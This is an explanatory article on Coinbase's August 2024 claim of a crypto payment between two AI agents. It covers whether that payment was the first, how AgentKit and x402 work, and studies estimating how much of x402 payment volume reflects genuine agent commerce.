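# Coinbase's August 2024 claim of a crypto transaction between two AI agents

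## What did Coinbase announce in August 2024, and why would an AI agent need a crypto wallet?

On 30 August 2024 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on the social network X that the company had witnessed its "first AI to AI crypto transaction" that week. He said one AI program had paid another in digital money and received text from a language model in return. He argued that AI programs will need to pay for things to be useful, and that crypto gives them a way to do it.

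A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads text and writes more of it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It might search the web, write some code and then fill in a form, with each step depending on the result of the last. Language models handle text in tokens, which are pieces of about a word or part of a word, and the companies that run the models charge by the token. In crypto, the word has an unrelated meaning, a unit of value recorded on a blockchain. Armstrong joked that the two agents "used tokens to buy tokens", meaning that they used crypto tokens to buy AI tokens.

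A blockchain is a ledger of payments copied across many computers, so that people can pay each other without a bank keeping the accounts. Money on it is held at addresses rather than in named accounts. A wallet is an address plus the means of signing payments from it, which requires a secret number called a private key. Whoever has the key controls the money. The money in this case was USDC, a "stablecoin", which is a crypto token meant to stay worth one US dollar. Circle issues it, and Coinbase helped launch it in October 2018, according to Fortune (2023). Base, where Armstrong said agents could now spend their USDC, is a low-cost blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, a much larger blockchain with its own currency, ether.

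### The weeks before the announcement

Coinbase had been promoting the idea to programmers since the middle of the month. On 12 August Yuga Cohler, a senior engineering manager at the Coinbase Developer Platform, which makes tools for programmers, demonstrated a program that pays people. A visitor picks the best of several images, connects a wallet and automatically receives a payment. Coinbase's *Empowering AI agents with programmable MPC Wallets* (2024) explains that developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' output, and that small crypto payments could reward raters anywhere.

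The sample code in Coinbase's documentation makes only symbolic payments. Each is a hundred-millionth of one ether, sent on Base Sepolia, the test version of Base, where the money is free and worthless. The programmer sets the amount in the code beforehand, so no language model decides how much to pay.

On 16 August, Coinbase's *Announcing the CDP AI Builder Program ($15K in grants available)* (2024) offered five grants of $3,000 each. Applicants had until 5 September to propose an AI bot that used Coinbase's MPC wallets, in which two parties each hold part of the signing secret. Coinbase said it created the programme because AI agents can't get a bank account to send or receive automated payments, and that "Building onchain fixes this." Coinbase's *Announcing* (2024), a post of 30 September, lists the five winners, including an automated organiser of video-game tournaments that pays out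 the prizes, and Shinkai, an app whose agents can pay other agents for services.

Armstrong also wrote that large language models "should have crypto wallets" and that every checkout would soon need to support AI agents as buyers, as quoted by Rokhy (2024) in *Coinbase Announces $15,000 Grant Program, Seeks To Solve Barrier to Building Apps*. He wrote this two weeks before he announced a transaction between two agents at the end of August.

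### The post of 30 August

According to Armstrong's post, reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *Crypto is the Money for AIs*, one agent bought AI tokens from another, "words basically from one LLM to another" (an LLM is a large language model). For example, an agent that needs a translation or a piece of analysis during a task could send a request to a second agent, pay it, and receive the text. Armstrong did not name the agents or say how much was paid. The title of BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Announces Its First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction on Base Sepolia Network* places the payment on a test network, where the currency has no monetary value.

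He wrote that agents could now use USDC on Base to pay people, merchants or other AIs, in transactions that are "instant, global, and free". "Instant" and "global" are reasonably accurate. A blockchain payment works at any hour, and the same way across borders as within them. By contrast, a shop that takes a card waits one to several days for its money, and up to 30 days if the payment crosses a border, as Simon Taylor explains in his Fintech Brainfood newsletter, *Agents will use cards first. Then stablecoins*.

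The "free" price seems to be an offer from Coinbase rather than a property of the blockchain. Base charges a fee for every transaction, and Coinbase's *Q4'24 Shareholder Letter* (2025) puts the median cost at under one cent. The grant announcement two weeks before the claim was more exact, describing USDC payments on Base as free for agents that used Coinbase's own MPC wallets.

Why should an agent need to pay for anything? Give one a task and come back in a few hours or days, Armstrong wrote, and it will have got no useful work done. He put part of this down to the technology, which he thought was improving (he named devin.ai, a coding agent), and the rest to the fact that agents could not buy what they needed. His list of things out of reach ran to

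- computing from Amazon's AWS, and the services of GitHub and Vercel, which host code and websites
- a plane ticket or a hotel room
- a scientific article behind a paywall
- a paid advertisement on X
- data from paid APIs, services that one program uses over the internet and pays for.

People already buy nearly all of these things by card, and Armstrong himself explained the problem by saying that agents "don't have a credit card" to use AWS. An agent with USDC can buy them only from sellers that accept USDC. Taylor wrote in 2026 that the difference between cards and stablecoins was still that sellers everywhere took cards, while many did not yet take stablecoins.

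That gap may be why Armstrong spent the rest of the post appealing to both sides of the market. He asked developers of language models to build in Coinbase's MPC wallets and linked to instructions. He told companies that sell services to get their shopping carts ready to be "AI checkout enabled". He ended by asking how big the AI-to-AI economy would be in a few years, but gave no estimate. Coinbase repeated the question in its post of 11 September and wrote that it could only imagine the answer. *Coinbase Developer Platform Lead Says “Ton of Demand” for AI-crypto Transactions* (Knight, 2024) summarises a television interview in which Nemil Dalal, the platform's product lead, was slightly more specific. He expected people to pay AIs for services such as automated trading, AIs to pay people such as online content creators, and AIs to pay one another for specialised tasks.

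### The bank-account argument

Alex Tabarrok, the economist who put the post on Marginal Revolution, read it favourably. Progress in crypto had been slow, he wrote, but AI might be its saving grace, since AIs can't get a bank account and can use cryptocurrencies. His comment is two sentences long, and he takes the point about banks as given. Spelled out, the reasoning that he and Armstrong share goes like this:

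1. To do useful work, agents need to buy things.
2. Agents cannot open bank accounts.
3. Agents can have crypto wallets.
4. Therefore crypto is the money that suits agents.

Hardly anyone disputes that agents will need to buy things, and card companies have since built products on that assumption. There is also little doubt that an agent can have a crypto wallet, because any computer can generate a private key in a moment. The case for using one depends mainly on the claim that agents cannot open bank accounts. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) reports the reason Armstrong gave in a post of 9 March 2026, which is that banks must verify their customers' identities under "Know Your Customer" rules and a program cannot pass the check. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* adds that the rules on signatures and liability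 also assume a person or a business.

All of this is true, but an agent can get the access to money it needs without having its own account. An employee can book a flight on the company card without having an account with the card's issuer. Similarly, a person or a company can open an account and let an agent spend from it, within limits. Virtual cards, which are card numbers issued without a physical card, already allow this. The owner can restrict one to a single purchase, a fixed budget or a particular shop.

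The payments company Stripe has built such a service for agents, which Hill describes in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The agent files a request that explains the purchase, the owner approves it on a phone or the web, and the agent receives a one-time card number that draws on the owner's ordinary cards and bank accounts. The agent never sees the underlying card details. *AI’s money bots are here and everyone wants to handle their cash* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that by March 2026 Mastercard had a service for agents open to American cardholders and Visa was testing one. Cards also let a cheated buyer recover the money, which stablecoin payments do not yet allow. Christian Catalini, an MIT professor who helped create Libra, the stablecoin project that Meta started, called the idea of agents running on crypto "overhyped" and expected the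 incumbents to dominate.

Armstrong made his claim before these services were available, when an agent had a harder time paying for anything than it does now, but virtual cards were on sale well before August 2024. An agent also needs an identifiable person to set up its wallet, just as it needs a person to lend it a card. Under Coinbase's own instructions, a developer must enter credentials issued by Coinbase before the agent gets a wallet. According to the small print of the grant announcement, using Coinbase's services may also depend on completing its onboarding process.

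Armstrong said in March 2026 that companies cannot issue traditional corporate cards to non-human entities, Live Bitcoin News reports. That doesn't rule out an agent using a card in the company's name. Sean Neville, who co-founded the company behind USDC, told Bloomberg that he expects AI software to hold one-time cards with spending limits.

The fact that cards handle some payments badly is a better argument for crypto than the claim that agents have no alternative. Taylor borrows an example from another writer, Noah Levine, in which a programmer spends four hours building a tool that provides financial data about public companies. Over the following week, someone else's agent sends the tool 40,000 requests and pays a tenth of a cent for each, or $40 in total. Card payments usually carry a fixed fee plus a percentage. If the fixed fee were 30 cents, charging for each request separately would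 cost $12,000 in fixed fees alone.

This is a real weakness of cards, but crypto can have it too. A fee of just under a cent on Base would be almost ten times the price of a call, so payments this small work only if the fee is far lower or somebody else pays it. Sellers can also avoid the problem by selling credit in advance or billing monthly, as AI companies commonly do for tokens. That works when buyer and seller expect to deal with each other again, but it suits an agent much less when it needs one answer from a seller it has just found.

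Levine's programmer also has no company behind the tool, no website and no terms of service. A payment processor takes on the risk of each seller it accepts, so it may well turn the programmer away, but anyone with a wallet address can receive USDC. The Bloomberg article concludes that for such sellers the choice may be "stablecoins or nothing". Buyers can face similar obstacles. Taylor imagines a business in which one agent directs a hundred others, each with its own budget. The lead agent could create wallets for them as needed, without asking anyone, whereas each new virtual card might cost $5. Such a business might also use a model in the United States, data from Europe and computers in Southeast Asia for a single job, and it could pay all three suppliers the same way with stablecoins.

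The strength of Armstrong's case therefore depends on how small the payments are and how independently agents act. Cosmo Jiang of Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, thinks autonomous software will favour stablecoins, but he told Bloomberg that "Agents that have humans in the loop probably don't need crypto." Erik Reppel, head of engineering at Coinbase's developer platform, expects consumers to use stablecoins for purchases under $5 and cards for the rest. If he is right, the plane ticket and hotel room on Armstrong's list would be paid for by card, and the paid data and AI tokens would be better candidates for crypto.

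### What Coinbase stood to gain

Coinbase had a financial interest in the conclusion that AI agents need crypto wallets. Circle backs USDC with reserves that earn interest, including US Treasury bills. Blockworks' *Coinbase takes stake in Circle, commits to ‘long term success’ of USDC* describes an August 2023 deal under which the two companies split equally the interest from the wider use of USDC. Coinbase receives all of the interest on USDC that customers keep with it, according to Stablecoin Insider, which reports that the companies renewed these terms in August 2026 to run until 2029. Coinbase therefore earned money from USDC held in an agent's wallet even if the agent never spent it, which helps explain how the company could afford to make the payments free.

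Coinbase earned $246.9 million in stablecoin revenue in the third quarter of 2024, the quarter of Armstrong's post, and about $910 million over the year, close to a seventh of its total revenue. It also collected fees from transactions on Base. The company wanted to bring a billion users onto blockchains, and in September 2024 it cited that goal as its reason for building tools for AI developers. An agent that paid with an ordinary bank card would not have added to Coinbase's stablecoin revenue or Base fees, or helped it reach that goal.

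## What is known about the transaction, and was it the first?

The public evidence for the transaction is Armstrong's post and a few later remarks by Coinbase and its staff. They don't establish whether real money moved or whether a language model chose to make the payment. The transaction may well have been Coinbase's first, as Armstrong claimed, but it was probably not the world's first. Agents on a network called Olas appear to have been buying work from one another, including the output of language models, since 2023.

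### Did real money move?

Armstrong published neither a transaction hash nor an address for the payment, and the journalists who covered his post did not supply one either. A transaction hash is a blockchain payment's unique identifier, and anyone who has it can easily verify the payment by looking up the two addresses, the amount and the time. The sample code in Coinbase's guide for AI developers produces a link to this record after each payment. Without a hash or an address, there is no practical way to pick this payment out from the others on the ledger, because an address does not show whether a person or an AI agent is using it.

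The transaction's date and currency are also less certain than the coverage implied. In the text that Marginal Revolution reproduced, Armstrong wrote that the transaction happened "this week". Several reports date it to 30 August, which is when he posted. He wrote that agents "can now use USDC on Base", but did not say that this payment was in USDC.

BeInCrypto reported that the money was worthless. It said Coinbase created an MPC wallet on Base Sepolia and filled it from a faucet, a service that hands out free test coins. The agent then sent crypto to another wallet, which "could belong to either a human user or another AI agent". This wording is odd for a specific payment between two agents, since the recipient would have to be an agent.

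The sequence BeInCrypto described would make sense in instructions for programmers, though, and Coinbase's guide to its image-rating demonstration has the same steps in the same order. The programmer creates the agent's wallet, funds it from the Base Sepolia faucet and sends crypto to a user. A further step covers receiving funds "from other agents or users". The guide survives in a later edition, which uses a new name for the wallets. Armstrong's post linked to Coinbase's instructions for AI wallets, so a reporter looking for technical detail would have gone there. BeInCrypto named no source, but it most likely mistook the demonstration, in which a program pays a person, for the transaction. If so, its article is no evidence about which network the two agents used.

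ChainCatcher's *A major step in the fission of AI + blockchain* (2024) repeats the story about test coins, but its only reference is the BeInCrypto article, so it is not independent confirmation. Md Nur, in *Double-clicking on AI-to-AI crypto transactions with Coinbase*, says the transaction took place on Base itself. That article is an interview with Hassan Ahmed, Coinbase's country director for Singapore, who confirmed that the company's MPC wallets were involved but gave no amount and did not name the agents.

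Coinbase's post of 11 September 2024 suggests that the payment came from outside the company. Coinbase wrote that it had seen the first AI-to-AI payments "happen out in the wild", a phrase software developers use for what their users do, as opposed to their own tests. Armstrong's word "witnessed" also fits that reading. In the September post, the sentence before the "wild" quote is about Shinkai, an app that later won a Coinbase grant. Shinkai lets people manage AI models and agents on their own computers or over a network, and its developers had just shown how easily they could connect Coinbase's wallets to a language model.

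Shinkai is therefore an obvious candidate, but Coinbase did not say that Shinkai's agents had paid anyone, and it did not name the buyer or the seller. It introduced the payments with the words "We also saw", which more naturally suggest a separate event.

The phrase "in the wild" does not show whether the money had any value, because outside developers can use test networks too. The same post weakly suggests that it did, since Coinbase specified that its own demonstration paid out in ether on the Base Sepolia test network but attached no such label to the payments it had seen elsewhere.

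A payment in test coins would still have shown that the software worked, but not that anyone was willing to sell to an agent for crypto, which Armstrong's argument about the AI-to-AI economy depends on.

### How autonomous was it?

The Defiant's *Coinbase Says it Unlocked First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction* attributes to Armstrong the claim that the transaction "didn't involve humans", but he did not write that. Md Nur also wrote that there was "no human involvement", yet in the same article Ahmed explained that MPC wallets let agents carry out transactions "while allowing a human to retain control". The two descriptions are compatible, because a person can be absent at the moment of payment and still have written the program, supplied the money or kept the power to stop it.

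People wrote the programs, gave the buying agent access to a wallet, and set up the selling agent to charge for its text.

According to ChainCatcher, Coinbase funded the wallet in advance, but the writer thought an agent could in principle open a wallet by itself and get past the human-visitor checks on the faucet that gives out test coins. In Coinbase's demonstration, the program requests its own test coins because the programmer wrote that instruction into the code. Real USDC has no such faucet, so a person has to send it to the wallet unless the agent has already earned some.

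Whether the payment counts as a purchase by an AI agent depends mostly on who chose to make it. A programmer could write a script that sends ten cents to a certain address and then passes a question to the language model there. Alternatively, a language model could find, partway through a task, that it needs a translation, compare two sellers and choose the one that charges ten cents. The blockchain entries could look identical, but only in the second case has an AI decided to buy something. Coinbase's demonstration used a preset payment, like the script. Neither Armstrong nor Ahmed said which kind of payment the August transaction was.

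Ahmed's remark about control concerns the power to stop a payment. Both parties to an MPC wallet must sign, so either can block a payment. That doesn't mean anyone examined this payment before it went through, and Ahmed did not say who could have blocked it.

### Was it the first?

Armstrong called it "our first", and PYMNTS likewise reported that Coinbase had overseen "its inaugural transaction" between two agents. But Eliaçık (2024), in *The first-ever AI-to-AI crypto transaction has just happened*, presented it as a first for AI agents in general, and so did The Defiant. By 11 September Coinbase was doing the same, writing of "the first AI to AI payments".

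By August 2024, developers had had tools for such payments for more than a year. On 6 July 2023, Lightning Labs, which builds software for fast, small bitcoin payments on a network called Lightning, released tools that let an agent hold, send and receive bitcoin. In *AI for All*, Osuntokun and Levin (2023) justified the tools by arguing that agents cannot easily use ordinary money, much as Armstrong later justified Coinbase's wallets.

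With these tools, a seller puts a gateway program in front of an online service. When an agent requests something, the gateway returns "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's early designers set aside for payments but that went largely unused. The agent pays over Lightning and gets access. The seller can vary the price with the choice of language model and the length of the question, so the product can be words from a language model, as Armstrong described. Osuntokun and Levin imagined a seller who charges for answers to a well-made prompt, and a buyer whose own agent judges the first answer and pays for more if it is good enough. In their worked examples, an agent only creates a bitcoin address and checks its balance. One agent could have bought text from another in July 2023, but Osuntokun and Levin did not report that any had.

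Skyfire, a start-up, also announced its product before Coinbase's transaction. Financial IT's *Introducing Skyfire* (2024) carried the launch announcement on 21 August, nine days before Armstrong's post. The announcement described the product as "the world's first payment network" for fully autonomous transactions among AI agents, language models and businesses. In VentureBeat's *Skyfire launches to let autonomous AI agents spend money on your behalf*, chief executive Amir Sarhangi said that agents could use it to make payments, receive them and hold balances. But Chowdhry (2024), in *Skyfire*, reported on 6 November that the company had gone live in "the last few weeks" and was processing payments between agents and businesses. By then Coinbase's venture capital arm had invested in it. There is no sign that Skyfire processed a payment from one agent to another before Coinbase's transaction.

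#### The case for Olas

Olas, originally called Autonolas, has a much stronger claim. It is a network of software agents that operate mostly on Gnosis Chain, a low-fee blockchain, and work mainly in prediction markets, where traders bet on whether an event will happen. CoinDesk's *Olas' Mech Marketplace Enables AI Agents to Hire Each Other for Help* explains why one such agent would pay another. The first can place bets and withdraw the winnings, but it may need a specialized agent to make the forecast.

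Olas calls the specialist a "mech". In *Olas || Quarterly Report*, 0xHaM-d writes that an agent puts a request on the blockchain and pays a fee in crypto, and the mech then picks a suitable AI tool, which may be a language model, runs the task and returns the result on the blockchain. Gnosis, an early backer of the project, wrote that it and Autonolas designed this division of labour together so that agents would "request and pay for services" as well as perform them. When the tool is a language model, this exchange is very close to the trade in Armstrong's post.

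Olas' *The 2021 Origin Story* (2025) dates the first transactions between its agents to 2023. The project's timeline is consistent with that, listing work on mechs with Gnosis Chain in the first half of 2023, then a hackathon built around a betting agent that uses them, and more than 110,000 transactions by the end of that September. Olas has an interest in these claims, but outsiders can count its agents' requests on a public blockchain, whereas they can't check Armstrong's payment that way.

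The number of payments between agents before August 2024 is harder to establish. Olas counted 270,000 transactions of all kinds by the end of 2023 and 915,000 by the end of June 2024. Its timeline first gives a separate figure for transactions between agents at the end of 2024, when they made up 1,632,262 of 2,723,630, or 60%. If the share had been the same in June, about 550,000 transactions between agents would have taken place by two months before Armstrong's post.

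That estimate could be far too high. Olas agents made about 1.8 million transactions in the second half of 2024 (1.3 million of them between July and September, according to Olas' *Q3 2024* (2024)), so the totals alone don't rule out that every transaction between agents came after June. That is very unlikely, though, because agents in the prediction business had made more than 880,000 transactions by the middle of the year, and since 2023 Olas had been promoting a betting agent that bought from mechs. The volume is also a poor guide to demand, because in 2024 Olas began rewarding agents' owners for activity on the blockchain. Still, a single genuine purchase before August 2024 would make Olas earlier than Coinbase.

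The better objection is that the buyers may not have been AI agents in the full sense. A language model could produce the forecast, but Olas does not say that a language model decided when to buy it, and a betting program can make that decision by fixed rules. The buyers also did not choose freely among sellers. David Minarsch, a founding member of Olas, told CoinDesk that agents could find one another only if a programmer had coded in the other's identity. Olas opened a marketplace on 27 February 2025 to change this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Olas launches decentralized AI marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2025). A human user also pays for each transaction, as 0xHaM-d notes. These points weaken the claim that Olas had a fully autonomous economy in 2023, but they do little to support Coinbase's claim to be first, since Armstrong did not say how his buyer chose its seller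 or where its money came from.

#### Looser and stricter definitions

There are older examples if the only requirement is that a program buys something with crypto by itself. In 2021 Olas demonstrated El Collectooorr, which bought digital artworks according to preset rules, although it ran on a test network and involved no second agent. In 2023 Olas had an agent called Governatooorr, which used a language model to read proposals put to a crypto organisation's members and cast votes on the blockchain, rather than make payments.

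The strictest definition would require one language model to decide on the purchase and another to supply the goods, for real money. No claim from before September 2024 includes enough detail to show that it meets all of these conditions. Coinbase's transaction might meet them, and a transaction hash with a short account of how the buyer worked would largely settle whether it does.

Companies can also claim a new first by adding a condition. On 18 December 2025, almost 16 months after Armstrong's post, Fetch.ai's *World’s First AI-to-AI Payment for Real-World Transactions* (2025) announced that two people's personal agents had agreed on a dinner plan, reserved a table through OpenTable and paid while their owners were offline. The owners had set spending limits beforehand, and the system could pay by Visa card, in USDC or in Fetch.ai's own crypto token. The new element was a purchase in the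 physical world. But Fetch.ai does not say that either agent paid the other. If an AI-to-AI payment means that one AI pays another, Armstrong's example fits better.

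## How do Coinbase's tools let an agent spend money, and how much are they used?

Coinbase's tools give a language model a list of wallet actions, then turn the model's choice into a signed payment. Since May 2025, agents have also been able to use a standard called x402 to request something from a web server and pay for it in the same exchange. Programs have made well over 100 million x402 payments, worth between $50 million and $100 million in total. Most of the payments on Base went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group. The payments that look like AI agents buying things total between about $150,000 and $2 million.

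### From MPC wallets to AgentKit

Two tools that people often link to the August 2024 transaction came out after it. Coinbase developer Lincoln Murr announced Based Agent on 26 October, eight weeks after Armstrong's post, and Coinbase released AgentKit on 8 November. The tool developers had in August was the MPC wallet.

A two-of-two MPC wallet, in which both parties must sign, has no complete private key anywhere. The developer's server and Coinbase each generate a secret random number. Combining the two numbers would produce the private key, but nobody combines them. To sign a payment, each side runs its half of the calculation on its own number and sends the other only intermediate results. This produces a single signature, which the blockchain checks like any other.

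Developers using the MPC wallet had to write their own agent, but Based Agent was a ready-made one. It was a template on Replit, a site where people write and run code in a web browser. Users copied the template and added access keys from Coinbase and OpenAI, according to Haig's *Coinbase Unveils Platform For Deploying AI Agents As Boom Continues*. Murr said this took five steps and less than three minutes. The finished agent could trade crypto tokens and post on X. In one mode it ran without instructions and could "just go off and do whatever it wants" on the blockchain, as Murr put it in CryptoSlate's *Coinbase developer launches new tool to help users build AI agents*.

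That was quite different from the plane-ticket purchases Armstrong had described, but it was timely. Earlier that month, an AI agent called Truth Terminal had promoted a joke crypto token, GOAT, whose market value then passed $685 million.

AgentKit was for developers building their own agents. According to Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024), it worked with models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and let the agents send money, swap crypto tokens or create new ones.

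### One payment with AgentKit

In Base's short guide to setting up AgentKit, the developer enters one key from Coinbase and one from a language-model company, and the program creates a wallet the first time it runs. Someone then has to fund the wallet. The owner could then, for example, ask the agent to pay a translator 5 USDC and give it the translator's address.

1. The program sends the request to the language model, together with a list of the actions AgentKit offers and the details each one requires.
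2. The model picks the transfer action and fills in the amount, the currency and the address. Its reply is still only text.
3. AgentKit turns that text into a request to Coinbase, and uses the developer's key to prove where the request comes from.
4. Coinbase's wallet service signs the payment. With a two-of-two wallet, the developer's server contributes its half here. The model never handles the private key.
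5. The signed payment goes to Base, whose computers check the signature and the balance and add the payment to the ledger. The program gets back a transaction hash and passes it to the model, which can tell the owner or carry on with the task.

Only the second step involves AI, and the sample code in Base's guide skips it by using a preset payment. The ledger doesn't show whether a payment involved AI, so it is hard to tell how much agents spend.

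### Buying something with x402

After an agent transfers money, the seller still has to notice the payment, work out who sent it and deliver the purchase. Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 to link the payment to the purchase. It uses the same HTTP status code, "402 Payment Required", that Lightning Labs had used for bitcoin payments two years earlier.

For example, an agent that needs a weather forecast costing three cents requests it from the seller's server. The server replies with the 402 code, the price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay. The agent's software signs an authorisation that lets the seller's address collect exactly three cents of USDC from the agent's wallet. The authorisation expires after a set time and carries a one-time number so that nobody can use it twice.

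The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The seller usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the seller's server releasing the goods after the payment has gone through. The exchange takes about a second, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

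To buy the same forecast by card, the agent would normally need an account with the seller or have to fill in a checkout page. A dishonest seller could try to charge the card again, whereas the x402 authorisation is good for only one payment of three cents. The card's fixed fee would also be about ten times the price of the forecast. But x402 lacks the card's protection if the forecast never arrives, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that nobody has settled how to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

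Estimates of the network fee on Base vary. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a study for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, puts the fee for such a payment at a hundredth of a cent. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled actual fees and found they were between a tenth and a quarter of a cent. Many x402 purchases are for no more than that, and depend on the facilitator to pay the fee.

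### What Coinbase has added since

Coinbase's 2026 products mostly make agent wallets and x402 payments available to people who don't write code and to businesses that want to sell to agents.

- Agentic Wallets (February) let an agent trade, earn interest-like returns and pay for services without a person's involvement, as Sogeti Labs describes them.
- Base MCP (May) connects a person's Base account to AI programs such as Claude and Cursor, so that an assistant can trade or lend from it, according to Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside tools.
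- Coinbase for Agents (June) gives an assistant its own account for trading and x402 purchases, with spending limits, as Riley reports in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026).
- On the selling side, Cloudflare, which developed x402 with Coinbase, released a gateway in July that lets websites charge agents for pages and data. In August Coinbase let businesses accept x402 at their existing checkouts, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026).
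- Wallet MCP (November) lets an assistant prepare transfers and trades for the user to approve, and make x402 purchases up to a cap, as Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026) describes.

The main alternatives are Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which extends the card system to purchases an agent starts, and Google's payments protocol, which covers cards and stablecoins. Google and Coinbase designed their schemes to work together, as Weiss (2025) reports in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*, so an agent may use both.

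### How many payments, and how much money?

Armstrong asked in 2024 how big the AI-to-AI economy would be in a few years. One widely repeated estimate is 176 million payments by AI agents, worth $73 million in total, or about 41 cents each. Chae (채, 2026) gives these figures in *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐*, a Korean news report of 7 September, and attributes the count to Keyrock. The figures come from Harvey's study, published in May, and cover the twelve months to April 2026. Keyrock produced the study with Coinbase and two other companies that build payment systems for agents, Tempo and Virtuals.

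Most of the payments were smaller than the average. The median was between one and ten cents, and 76% were below 30 cents, so a few larger payments must account for much of the money.

Other sources give higher and lower figures. According to Chae, Coinbase said x402 handled more than $100 million in its first year. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a newer count of 138 million payments on Base alone, by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the crypto-tracing firm TRM Labs, found more payments than Keyrock did, but their total value was $20 million lower.

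| Count | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa, without identified fake and test payments | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

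The counts probably differ partly because nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the ledger shows only a USDC transfer that the payer authorised by signature, a method other services also use. Analysts therefore narrow the search to transfers submitted by known x402 facilitators. Bitquery instead counted all signature-authorised USDC transfers on five blockchains, which totalled $2.59 billion in August 2026. But 88% of that money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

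### How much of it is real commerce?

Ling and colleagues, a group at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, made the most thorough attempt to find out. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went afterwards, and checked whether a payment ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They could not use the usual signs of fake trading, such as constant activity and identical amounts, because a genuine agent may behave the same way.

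Of the payments on Base, 15% went to recipients with no visible link to the payer. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The remaining 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a completely closed loop.

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, an operator funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to the operator's address. About 98% of the money then returned to its source, so the payments cost the operator only $6,917.

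A high payment count can be useful because public league tables rank x402 services by their number of payments, and traders buy some crypto tokens because they believe x402 is growing. A high count is also very cheap to produce when facilitators cover the network fees. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the daily number of payments dropped by about 684,000. Some of the operators shut down their wallets within days of the change, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

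Much of the early enthusiasm for x402 also came from PING, a joke crypto token that people obtained by making x402 payments. Chae reports estimates by Chainalysis and others that PING accounts for about half of all x402 payments. Unless those estimates cover an earlier period, they are hard to reconcile with the study of Base, which found that most payments stayed within linked groups.

The 64% is less damning than the 21%, because a company that manages wallets for thousands of customers' agents might fund them all from one account, and payments between those wallets could reflect real purchases. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate that genuine spending between independent parties was between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they could not show to be fictitious. The lower one includes only payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers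 with no visible link to them. The true figure could be well above the minimum, since a seller need not be in the catalogue. However, the catalogue's 25,163 entries for Base in June 2026 led to only 811 different payment addresses, of which 249 had ever taken in $10 or more.

The data firm Artemis also classed many x402 payments as "gamed", an average of 64% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Artemis keeps its method private so that operators can't adapt to it, which also makes the result hard to check. Volume estimates depend heavily on the method used. For one 30-day period, x402's own website listed $24 million and Artemis counted less than $2 million, according to CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*.

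Bitquery found about 1,300 sellers on Base that took at least ten payments in July 2026, and roughly three quarters of them were still selling in August. The typical seller earned $2.50 in July.

### How much is one AI agent paying another?

Even a genuine purchase may not involve AI, since any script can pay by x402. To estimate how much agents spent, Hodge first removed wallets paying themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, on the theory that an agent buys different things while a script repeats the same purchase. This gave an upper estimate of 7.5% of the remaining amount, or about $1.9 million since May 2025. A stricter test, which also required months of activity and either several sellers or an entry in a public register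 of agents, gave 0.6%, or about $150,000.

The theory is debatable because an agent that needs the same stock price every hour would fail both tests, as Hodge acknowledges, and a script that pays varying prices could pass the looser one. But the true share would have to be many times his upper estimate for agents to account for most of the remaining money. He estimates that agents currently spend between $5,000 and $11,000 a month.

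These estimates test only whether the buyer is an AI agent. In Armstrong's AI-to-AI economy the seller must be one too, so by the same tests the total is at most $1.9 million and probably much less. If agents were widely hiring one another, many wallets would both earn and spend. Ling and colleagues found that buyers and sellers on Base were almost entirely separate and that each large seller was paid by its own set of wallets, as would be expected from a collection of ordinary paid services. There are individual examples of agents hiring each other, such as a project called Robin, described by Chae, in which one agent hired another and paid it by x402.

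All of this leaves out what agents spend by card or through other systems, but it covers the kind of payment Coinbase built its tools for. x402 is the most widely used crypto standard for such payments.

### Armstrong's forecast

When Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026, it cited projections that agents could handle about 20% of e-commerce by 2030. In late July, Armstrong said agents would eventually transact more than all humans combined.

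So far, spending has not grown steadily towards either. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that x402 volume, adjusted for fake activity, had fallen 77% from its peak in November 2025. According to Hodge, the number of agents paying by x402 rose in the spring of 2026 and then fell back. Sellers have only recently had simple ways to accept these payments, so the figures may improve as more sellers accept them.

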